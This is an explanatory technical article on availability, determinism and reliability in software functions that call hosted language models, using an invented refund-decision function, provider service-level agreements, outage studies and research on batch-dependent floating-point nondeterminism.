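# Availability, determinism and reliability in software functions that call a language model

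## A function that calls a language model, and the code that depends on it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers can build one into ordinary software by writing a function that sends it a question and returns the answer to other code. A *model-backed function* is a function that gets its return value, wholly or partly, from a language model. Its *caller* is the code that uses that value. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) lists typical jobs for these functions: extracting fields from documents, turning questions into database queries, answering questions about company policy, and routing requests. Code usually parses the results, stores them, joins them to company data or acts on them, rather than just displaying them for people to read.

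When such a function misbehaves, developers tend to call it "unreliable" or "non-deterministic", whatever the fault. In Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs* (2025), Jeremy Edberg, chief executive of the software company DBOS, calls AI "inherently unreliable because you can't get the same answer twice", then immediately discusses answers that never arrive or that break off in the middle. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* uses the same word for small input changes that cause large output changes, contradictory answers to one prompt, and answers in the wrong format. These are different faults, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others. For instance, resending a request after a timeout doesn't prevent contradictory answers.

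### A refund decision

For example, an online shop might want to handle refund requests automatically. Its developers write a function, `decide_refund`, that receives an order number, a customer number and the customer's message. It returns one of three words as the decision and a reason in free text.

```python
class RefundDecision(BaseModel):
    decision: Literal["approve", "deny", "escalate"]
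    reason: str

result = decide_refund(order_number, customer_number, message)

if result.decision == "approve":
    pay_refund(order_number)
elif result.decision == "deny":
    send_refusal(customer_number, result.reason)
else:
    queue_for_staff(order_number, result.reason)
```

The last seven lines are the calling code. If the decision is "approve", the shop pays the refund without an employee looking at the case first. The shop specifies that the refund policy and the content of the message determine the decision. The two numbers identify the case, and the reason may mention them, but they must not affect the decision.

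The example is invented, but it is close to one of the five tasks that Shapiro and colleagues use to compare software libraries. In that task, the model reads a made-up support request and returns a classification, a proposed tool, a recommendation and a flag for human review.

### One call, step by step

The function first builds the *prompt*, the text that it will send to the model. It does so from a *prompt template*, which Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, define as static text combined with dynamic placeholders. The template for `decide_refund` might read:

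```
You handle refund requests for an online shop.
Approve if the item arrived damaged or did not arrive.
Deny if the customer only changed their mind.
Escalate if the message does not make clear which applies.
```

Order: {order_number}
Customer: {customer_number}
Message: {message}
```

Mao and colleagues sort the placeholders they found in open-source applications into four types, two of which appear in this template. The message is the main content for the model to work on. The two numbers are metadata, like the usernames and language settings that many real templates include. This distinction is lost when the code fills in the template, because the model receives the three separate parameters as one string, in which the order number is a few characters among several hundred.

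The function then sends the prompt over the network to a *hosted model*, one that runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The request also specifies the model and the maximum length of the answer, and may include other settings. The developer chooses a deadline, say ten seconds, after which the function stops waiting.

The model on the server processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different pick early on can change everything after it.

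*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. At temperature *T*, the server raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose the next token must be the decision, each of the three words is a single token, and the probabilities at temperature 1 are 60% for "approve", 30% for "deny" and 10% for "escalate". At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so temperature zero conventionally means always picking that token.

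Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove chance, because the probabilities themselves can shift a little from run to run. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random picks, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that even then "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed". The developer may also be unable to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers using Claude Fable 5.2 to omit it, along with two related settings that narrow the choice to the most likely tokens. On the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, any non-default value returns an error.

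The developer usually cannot see the token probabilities either. A 60–30 split between approving and denying a refund would show how close the function came to denying a refund it approved. According to O'Reilly, OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided them, and Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

The server returns text, but the caller needs a typed value. Developers usually ask for JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that nearly every programming language can read. If they ask only in the prompt, the model may rename a field, leave one out or add a friendly sentence before the JSON. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats relying on such a request as a recognisable design fault. It also describes a worse case, in which a cut-off answer is mistaken for a successful one.

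The usual remedy is a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have, their types and their allowed values. For `decide_refund`, the schema is the `RefundDecision` class above. With *structured output*, the developer sends the schema with the prompt, and the provider enforces it while the model generates the answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes how this works through constrained decoding, in which the service compiles the schema into a grammar that limits which tokens the model can produce at each point. When the answer so far is an opening brace and the field name "decision", only tokens that can begin one of the three allowed words remain possible, but the choice among the three words still depends on the model's probabilities.

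With structured output, the model generates fields in the order the schema lists them, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*. So `decide_refund` produces its decision first, then generates the reason from text that already contains the decision. If the model had picked "deny", it would then have produced a reason for denying.

Some answers still break the schema. The model may refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal may not fit the schema. Anthropic's service returns refusals with status code 200, which normally means success, so a function that checks only the status code will miss them. An answer that reaches the length limit is cut off there and may be incomplete. The function therefore still checks what it receives. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) gives code for a typical loop, for models that get the schema only in the prompt. The loop sends the prompt and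 tries to parse the reply into the typed schema. If parsing fails, it sends the list of errors back to the model and tries again, up to three more times. If the call to the service fails, the loop stops and records an "api_error", to separate network failures from malformed replies in the log.

*Mockingbird* (2025) replaces the entire body of a function with a language model. The developer writes only the function's declaration. The platform turns the parameters and return type into JSON schemas, and the model supplies the return value. Other code can call the function as it would any other.

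A function that calls a language model resembles an ordinary function only in its type. As Shapiro and colleagues explain, a schema governs whether the code accepts a value, but does not establish that the value is appropriate for the business decision. For example, `{"decision": "deny", "reason": "The customer had a change of mind."}` satisfies the schema even if the customer's parcel arrived in pieces. OpenAI also warns that a model will try to fill in the schema when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent content to do so. A customer who asks about opening hours could therefore receive a refund decision.

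### What a caller can normally count on

Suppose that a programmer had written `decide_refund` without a model, as a keyword rule that approves the refund if the message contains "damaged" or "never arrived" and otherwise escalates. It would be a poor function, since a customer who wrote that a kettle came "with a cracked base" would have to wait for a member of staff. But the caller could count on three things. The function would return unless a bug made it crash or loop forever. It would make the same decision for the same message until someone edited the code. And the order number could not affect the decision, because anyone can see from the code that the function never uses it.

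Calling a hosted model makes a function less available, less deterministic and less reliable. Programmers have long had ways to handle lost availability, since any function that depends on a remote service can time out. They are also fairly familiar with nondeterminism, because plenty of ordinary code uses random numbers or reads the clock.

The third is stranger, because every token of the prompt goes into the calculation of every token of the answer. The order number is therefore an input to the decision whether or not the developers want it to be, and they can't inspect a line of code to see whether it affects the result. Adding "disregard the order number" to the template may weaken its influence, but that instruction is only more text in the same calculation. The developers could restore the old assurance for that field by leaving the number out of the prompt. They can't leave out a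 greeting, a spelling mistake or the choice between "the base is cracked" and "there's a crack in the base", because these are part of the message the model has to read.

### Three questions

Each of these losses raises its own question about `decide_refund`, or about any model-backed function:

- *Availability*: does a usable response come back within the deadline?
- *Determinism*: does the same input give the same output every time?
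- *Reliability*: do repeats of one input, and different inputs that mean the same, get answers that mean the same?

Engineers often use "reliability" more broadly, to mean the probability that a system meets its requirement without failure in a stated use. This is *operational reliability*, and a timeout counts against it. A `decide_refund` function that promptly denied every request in the same words would do well on availability, determinism and reliability in the narrower sense, even if its answers were wrong.

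Availability, determinism and reliability fail one at a time in this invented log. All four calls use customer number 7731 and the message "The kettle arrived with a cracked base. Please refund me."

| Call | Order number | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48213 | approve | The kettle arrived damaged. |
| 2 | 48213 | (none) | (timeout after 10 seconds) |
| 3 | 48213 | approve | The base was cracked on delivery, so a refund is due. |
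| 4 | 48214 | deny | The message does not prove that the fault was there on delivery. |

Call 2 is a failure of availability. It does not contradict call 1, because there is no second answer to compare with the first.

Call 3 sends exactly the same input as call 1. An answer arrives in time and means the same as before, but the text is different, so the function is not deterministic. (If the developers compare only the decision field, they will find no difference.)

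In call 4, the customer has bought a second kettle and has the same complaint. The answer arrives in time and fits the schema. This call does not test determinism, because its input differs from that of call 1. But the only difference is one digit of the order number, which under the shop's specification must not affect the decision, and the decision has changed. If the function approved order 48213 and denied order 48214 in the same words on every attempt, it would be fully deterministic and still unreliable. The developers cannot tell from the log alone whether the digit caused the denial, because a function that picks tokens at random might also have denied order 48213 on another try, so they would need many calls to find out.

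### Why the decision matters more than the wording

The caller's code branches only once, on the value of `decision`. Calls 1 and 3 take the same branch and pay the same refund, and nothing in the program depends on how the explanation is worded. The shop has no reason to object to the different wording, and may even prefer varied replies.

Call 4 takes another branch and refuses a customer with a valid claim, though nothing in the shop's policy accounts for the difference from call 1. Nothing signals an error to the program either. The denial is a valid value of the right type with a fluent reason attached, so the caller acts on it. A timeout, by contrast, raises an error, and the caller can try again or pass the case to staff. Stack Overflow warns against both double-charging credit cards and providing conflicting results. Careful retrying prevents the double charge but not the conflicting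 results, because no error occurs to trigger a retry.

Some changes of wording do matter, though. If the reason also promised the customer a replacement kettle, it would be a different answer, even under the same decision. Differences that a reader would not notice can also break code. Anthropic does not guarantee that values listed in a schema will be returned with the same capitalisation, and the errors typically occur in the first letter of a word after a space. If the shop had named its third option "escalate to staff", the function could return "escalate To staff", and a caller that tested for the exact string would not recognise it. Anthropic advises comparing such values without regard to case.

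## Availability: whether a usable response comes back

Developers can express availability as a share of requests. If `decide_refund` receives 10,000 requests in a month and gives a usable answer to 9,950 of them within its ten-second limit, its availability for the month is 99.5%. Providers more often publish *uptime*, the share of time a service was working.

The two figures can differ because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, 200 of them between eight and nine in the evening and two between four and five in the morning. A complete one-hour outage lowers the day's uptime to 95.8% whenever it happens. Availability measured by request falls to 80% if the outage covers that evening hour, but only to 99.8% if it covers the early morning hour. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* adds that a narrow definition of downtime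 can leave out problems that affect a customer's users.

### What providers count as a failed request

A *service-level agreement* is a contract in which the provider promises a certain uptime and credits the customer's bill if the service falls short. To read one, it helps to know three groups of status codes. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s normally mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on the server.

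Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, counts only codes in the 500s as errors. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for running models from several companies, counts requests that return "a 500 error code". Microsoft's agreement for its online services (2025) counts any code that indicates failure and gives the 500s as its example. The three companies calculate a monthly percentage from these errors in different ways.

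| Agreement | How errors become uptime | Credit starts below |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Gemini | A minute counts as down only if it belongs to a run of at least five minutes with more than 5% errors | 99.5% for most models |
| AWS, Bedrock | The share of requests without errors in each five-minute interval, averaged over the month | 99.9% |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Foundry Models | The error rate in each minute, averaged over the month | 99.9% |

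Under Google's definition, a service would have 100% uptime even if it failed 4% of requests in every minute of the month, or went down completely for four minutes in every hour. Amazon and Microsoft count an interval without requests as fully available. If a shop sends requests steadily for eight hours a day and 0.25% of them fail, the uptime under their definitions is about 99.92%, too high for a service credit, although only 99.75% of the requests succeed.

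Google's agreement excludes errors caused by quotas or by a customer setting a deadline shorter than the server's default. Microsoft's excludes attempts to exceed a quota. It also excludes slowness when the service is still available, unless the agreement for that service sets a speed target. Amazon's excludes unavailability due to "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". All three agreements count a reply with a success code as a success, whatever text it contains.

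### Which responses are usable

The shop therefore needs its own definition of a usable response. A workable rule is that a response is usable if it arrives before the deadline and the specification would accept it as the answer to *some* valid request, even if it is the wrong answer to this one. A denial for a kettle that arrived broken is wrong, but it is still usable because other customers should get a denial. The error counts against correctness or reliability, not availability. Half a JSON object is unusable because no customer should get one. With this rule, developers can measure availability without knowing the right answer to each request.

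Developers and providers disagree most often about rate limits. A server returns status code 429 when it declines a request because of too much traffic. Google Cloud's *API errors* explains that the code can mean either that the customer has exceeded a quota or that the shared servers are overloaded. A fault elsewhere can also cause it. Pingoru's *Google incident* reproduces a report of a configuration change to Google's safety filter that led to 429 and 503 errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. In each case the caller gets no decision, so the request counts against the function's availability. According to its *AI Gateway* (2025), GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, reports Google's 429 errors to its own customers as server errors and counts them against its own allowance for failures.

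A late answer also counts as a failure, because the caller has stopped waiting. Providers' speed targets offer limited protection against this. Google's target for certain Gemini models is for median tokens per second, measured from the first token after the model's internal reasoning to the last. A model could reason for thirty seconds and then write its answer fast enough to meet the target, long after `decide_refund` had timed out. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* also bases its speed targets on medians, taken over five-minute periods, so nearly half of the requests can be slower than the target.

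A truncated answer is unusable if the specification requires the missing part. For example, `decide_refund` may receive a readable "deny" but only half of the explanation. The shop sends that explanation to the customer, so it should count the answer as a failure. Truncation is harder to notice in plain text than in JSON, where the closing brace would be missing. With plain text, the developer has to check the field in which the provider reports why generation stopped.

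Empty answers are easier to judge, but they aren't always easy to notice. The data scientist Andrew Wheeler wrote a programming book whose examples call several providers' models each time the book is compiled. In *Some notes on the unreliability of LLM APIs*, he describes a DeepSeek model on Amazon's service that occasionally returned a response with no content. The call raised no error, and the program failed a few lines later when it tried to read the missing text.

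A refusal is unusable for `decide_refund` because it contains none of the three decisions. For a public chatbot that is supposed to decline dangerous requests, a refusal is sometimes the correct answer, and the chatbot counts as available when it gives one. Unlike timeouts, refusals depend on what the customer wrote, so the same few customers may never get an answer, even with retries.

Output that breaks the schema counts as a failure only if the function can't repair it in time. Wheeler occasionally received JSON from Anthropic with an extra closing bracket, which crashed the book's example code but would have gone unnoticed in Wheeler's code at work because of how it parses the text. Developers should therefore measure availability where the function returns its value to the caller, after any repairs, and log the provider's raw failures separately.

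The hardest case is a polite apology. When Wheeler asked a Google model to use map data, the call often succeeded but the answer amounted to "I cannot find any google maps data right now". If the specification allows "no data found" as an answer, this response is usable, though it may be wrong. If the specification requires a place for every valid request, the response is unusable, and the developer must write a check that recognises it. The current schema allows only three decisions, so an apology can only appear in the reason beside one of them. Adding a fourth value, "unable to answer", makes the apology easier to recognise and lets the function report the problem to the caller.

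### Calls in series, and retries

Many applications need several model calls for one result. The shop might translate a customer's message, extract the complaint, decide on the refund and then draft a reply. Suppose each call is available 99.5% of the time, the uptime Google promises for most Gemini models and the target in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). If the calls fail independently, the chance that all four succeed is

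0.995^4 ≈ 0.980

so about 20 refunds in every thousand fail, rather than five.

Retrying appears to solve the problem with little extra work. If a call fails with probability 0.005 and the function retries once, both attempts fail with probability 0.005 × 0.005, assuming the failures are independent, and availability rises to 99.9975%. A series of four such calls succeeds about 99.99% of the time.

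This calculation again assumes independent failures. If the retry fails with probability *c* after the first attempt has failed, availability with one retry is 1 − 0.005*c*, which is 99.75% when *c* is 0.5. During a complete outage that outlasts the deadline, *c* is 1 and the retry does not help. For calls in series, shared outages give higher availability than independent failures at the same failure rate per call. If all four calls always fail together, the chain is available 99.5% of the time, the same as a single call.

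Real failures cluster in time. In *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a developer on Google's forum reports sending 1,987 requests and retrying each up to five times, with growing pauses. About 4.6% still failed, although the developer's usage was well below its quotas. If the six attempts had failed independently, each would have needed about a 60% chance of failing to produce that result. Instead, the developer saw almost no errors for days, then bursts on particular days.

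A retry sent to another region can also fail for the same reason as the original request. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 29 May 2026 that affected its OpenAI service in multiple regions for almost seven and a half hours. The cause was high memory use in a backend service that distributes requests.

Retries also take time. If `decide_refund` waits the full ten seconds for its first attempt, it has no time left for a second. If it allowed each attempt four seconds, it would abandon some answers that would have arrived in five. In the forum developer's log, the average response took about 3.1 seconds, and the slowest 1% took at least 44 seconds.

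### What the incident records show

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu collected 8,189 reports on 30 providers from official status pages, archived copies, monitoring sites and news, then merged duplicates into 5,868 incidents because companies report outages differently. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage.

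Among the seventeen providers that build their own large models, Wu counted 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, totaling 2,586.5 hours. OpenAI had 175 of these disruptions, totaling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totaling 838 hours. Each company's total is a little over 5% of the period. At least one of the seventeen providers had a disruption during about 14% of all hours.

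These percentages count each incident for its whole duration, even if it affects only one model, one feature or a small share of requests, so they do not mean that OpenAI and Anthropic were available only 95% of the time. Total incident time can be much longer than actual downtime. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) puts Anthropic's official incidents in December 2025 at about 184.5 hours in total, a quarter of the month. IsDown, which sells outage monitoring, cautions that a company with more incidents may simply report them more openly.

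Another weakness of the percentages on status pages is that they are averages, and one customer's availability can be far worse. OpenAI notes on its status page that its figures combine all service tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's figure may vary. Nguyen Xuan (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Availability rate down to 65%. 503 error*, reported frequent failures on requests of about 10,000 tokens to GPT-4o. The shop would therefore learn more from its own request log than from a provider's public figure.

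*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses internal records to classify the causes of all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft service that runs AI models, from April to June 2025. About 60% came from the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty machines, caused another 20%. Almost all the incidents (96%) affected only one endpoint each, an endpoint being the address to which callers send requests for a particular model. This suggests that retrying at a different endpoint would often work, though the figures cover only one company over three months.

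Counting only errors in the 500s can miss incidents. In the same data, 26 of the 156 incidents, about one in six, had an error code in the 400s, and most of those were timeouts. Model providers rarely give outside companies this much detail. Wu found that 95% of the providers' status reports give no root cause. Among the few that do, the most common cause was a fault in an underlying cloud service (27%), followed by deployment or configuration changes (20%) and overload (19%).

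Wu built the registry to study automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to about two thirds of its usual level, while programs that were already running traded as usual. Wu concludes that the traders depend on AI to write their programs but not to run them. `decide_refund`, by contrast, needs the model for every request, so it stops working when the model is unavailable.

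### When the service is up but the answers get worse

A service can return every answer on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded its Claude models' responses in this way in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users received one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

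The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an Anthropic notice that Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours.

The third was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. It affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the server drops "approve" from the earlier `decide_refund` split of 60% "approve", 30% "deny" and 10% "escalate", and rescales the rest, the function denies the refund 75% of the time. The shop receives a quick, well-formed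 denial with a success code, so the request counts as available.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its routine evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use.

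Detection is often slow for this kind of fault. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Some of that gap may exist because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But the researchers also found that many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and that users often had to report invalid answers themselves. Invalid answers were the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand.

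Answers can also get worse when neither the model nor the provider's programming interface has changed. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, led to weeks of complaints. All three were in the software around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to reduce delays and reversed the change on 7 April. Another change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). The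 shop's developers maintain the same kind of software around `decide_refund`, and an edit to the prompt template could make the function's decisions worse without producing an error.

### Failover to another model

*Failover* means sending a request to a substitute when the first choice fails. Some forms keep the same model. For instance, OpenAI sells faster processing at a higher price, but according to its *Fast mode FAQ*, it may occasionally move a request to standard processing when traffic rises too quickly. The reply includes a field naming the tier that served the request, but a developer who never reads it may notice only a slower answer.

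Switching to another company's model can improve availability more. Two providers at 99.5% each would together reach 99.9975% if their failures were independent, although two companies that rent the same cloud can go down together. But the second model has different probabilities for the same prompt. Suppose the first model approves a borderline refund request 90% of the time and the second only 40%. A customer's chance of a refund then depends on whether the first provider was working at the time, which the shop's policy surely doesn't allow. The shop in effect has two functions, so it needs to test both and record which one made each decision.

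Reaching the same model through a different company is a smaller change, but it can still affect the quality of responses. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. But a routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour, compared with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's.

The shop could instead return "escalate" whenever the model fails and let staff decide. This keeps a second model out of the decision, and the caller always receives a valid value. The developers should still log these cases as availability failures. Otherwise the function would appear 100% available even on a day when every call to the model failed and every refund request went to staff.

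## Determinism: whether the same input gives the same output

Two outputs of a model-backed function can be the same at three levels. The strictest is *bits*, where the tokens and the exact probabilities the model computed to produce them all match. The next is *text*, where every character matches. The loosest is the *parsed answer*, where the value that the caller extracts, such as "approve", matches. Identical bits mean identical text, and identical text means an identical parsed answer if the parser is deterministic. The reverse isn't always true. Calls 1 and 3 in the refund log gave the same decision with different reasons, so only their parsed answers matched.

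"The same input" also needs a careful definition. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a server must hold fixed to be expected to give identical output: the prompt, the model's weights, the sampling settings, the seed, the hardware, the software, and the way the model is divided among chips. If all of these stay the same, a deterministic server must give the same tokens regardless of which other requests it is handling or the order in which they arrived. This guarantee does not extend to different chips or software versions, because these can change the arithmetic.

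For `decide_refund`, the prompt is the whole filled-in template. If the developers added today's date to it, the input would change every day. On a hosted model, they control only the prompt and perhaps some sampling settings, while the provider controls everything else.

### From a random pick to a rounding error

The first cause of variation is deliberate. With the earlier 60–30–10 split between the three decisions, two identical requests get the same decision only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A seed removes this variation because the server then computes its "random" numbers from the seed by a fixed rule. On a busy server, each request needs its own sequence of random numbers, because if requests shared one, a new request would change which numbers the others received. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes per-request seeds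 in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The same input and seed then give the same pick at any temperature.

Outputs still vary at temperature zero because computers round. They store most non-whole numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example in Python, where `1e20` is a one followed by twenty zeros:

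```python
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20   # gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)   # gives 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change so large a number, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. The order of additions therefore affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

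A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and the order in which it adds them depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests together in *batches* to keep their chips busy. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, on a chip with two processors. If the request is alone, the software splits the sum between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, both processors are already in use, so one of them computes the whole sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

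The same input can give different outputs because the batch it is processed in changes, even though the arithmetic for a given batch is repeatable. Many people instead attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they finish. A model's ordinary computation almost never uses this kind of addition. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical bits every time.

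According to *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), fixing the order of additions inside each routine isn't quite enough. The serving software also chooses between routines based on batch size, and two routines can round the same sum differently. Servers also store their work on earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way, and this reuse can change how they group additions.

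### How one token changes the rest

These differences are tiny, and most do not change the text, because the most likely token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, a slight change in rounding can make "butter" the more likely token.

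Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often a change in batch size changes the token a model chooses. They ran five open models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero and compared each answer, generated in batches of various sizes, with a fixed reference. They counted only up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. Changing the batch size changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of the five models, the reference token was always among the top three candidates in the other run.

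When the same input is run again, any given token rarely changes, but a long answer can often differ by at least one token. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, and the changes are independent, a 200-token answer has about a 63% chance of containing at least one change.

Once one token differs, everything after it can change. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text.

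`decide_refund` produces its decision before its reason. At temperature zero, rounding can therefore change the decision only if the two most likely decisions are almost tied, for example at 45.01% and 44.99% rather than 60% and 30%. Rounding is more likely to change the answer of a model that reasons at length first, because a changed token anywhere in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

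### A deterministic server can still vary for each user

Thinking Machines Lab points out that an ordinary server is deterministic in the sense that it would produce the same outputs if it received the same set of requests, grouped the same way. But a user sends only one of those requests and can't see the rest. If the shop sends the same request at eight in the evening and at four in the morning, it might share a batch with a hundred others the first time and with two the second, so the output can differ even though the shop's input hasn't changed.

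(The other requests don't leak into the answer. Their text plays no part in the calculation for the shop's request, but their number and length affect how the server divides up the work.)

The missing property is *batch invariance*, which means a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. In the four-number example, a batch-invariant server would compute (a + b) + (c + d) however many requests arrived. It would sometimes do unnecessary work, since splitting the sum helps only when a processor would otherwise be idle.

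In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines whose results depended on batch size and repeated the test, all 1,000 completions were identical.

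This is good evidence for the cause, because the lab changed only the order of arithmetic and the variation disappeared. The experiment doesn't show how much the variation matters to a caller. Both versions are true where the texts first differ, because Queens is part of New York City. The lab counted 80 distinct texts but didn't report whether any of them contradicted each other.

### What researchers measured in 2024

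Two years ago, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured text and parsed answers separately. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. They ran every question ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They then reported two figures:

- *TARr@N*, the total agreement rate for raw text, is the percentage of questions on which all N runs gave exactly the same text.
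- *TARa@N*, the total agreement rate for answers, is the percentage on which all N runs gave the same parsed answer, such as option (a).

Neither figure depends on whether the answer was right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Subject | Same parsed answer in all ten runs (TARa@10) | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
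| Humorous changes to band and film names | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On the band and film names, GPT-4o never worded an answer the same way all ten times, but the option it chose almost never changed. A developer who compared only the text would have judged the function very inconsistent. In college mathematics, the parsed answer itself changed on half of the questions, which a caller would notice. Longer answers also tended to vary more, as expected if each token is another chance for the output to change.

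The best-known figure from this work, a gap of "up to 70%" between best and worst performance, is easy to misread because it compares calculated scores. For Mixtral, an open model, on college mathematics, Atil and colleagues calculated a best possible score of 75% by counting a question as correct if *any* of the ten runs got it right. They calculated a worst possible score of 3% by counting it as correct only if *every* run did. No actual run had either score, and accuracy differed between runs by up to 15 percentage points.

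The parsed figures also depend on the researchers' parser, which they admit contains many hard-coded rules. For GPT-3.5 without worked examples, they report higher agreement for text (97.2%) than for parsed answers (95.6%) on the band and film names. That should be impossible if identical text always parses the same way, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because other companies ran the models. But when they ran the smaller Llama 3 on their own machine without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. This fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab gave a year later.

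### How often server load changes the answer

Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of load on more recent software. They ran GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers, at temperature zero under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. They kept the prompts, model and machine the same.

| Model | Problems whose text changed with load | Problems whose final answer changed |
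|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

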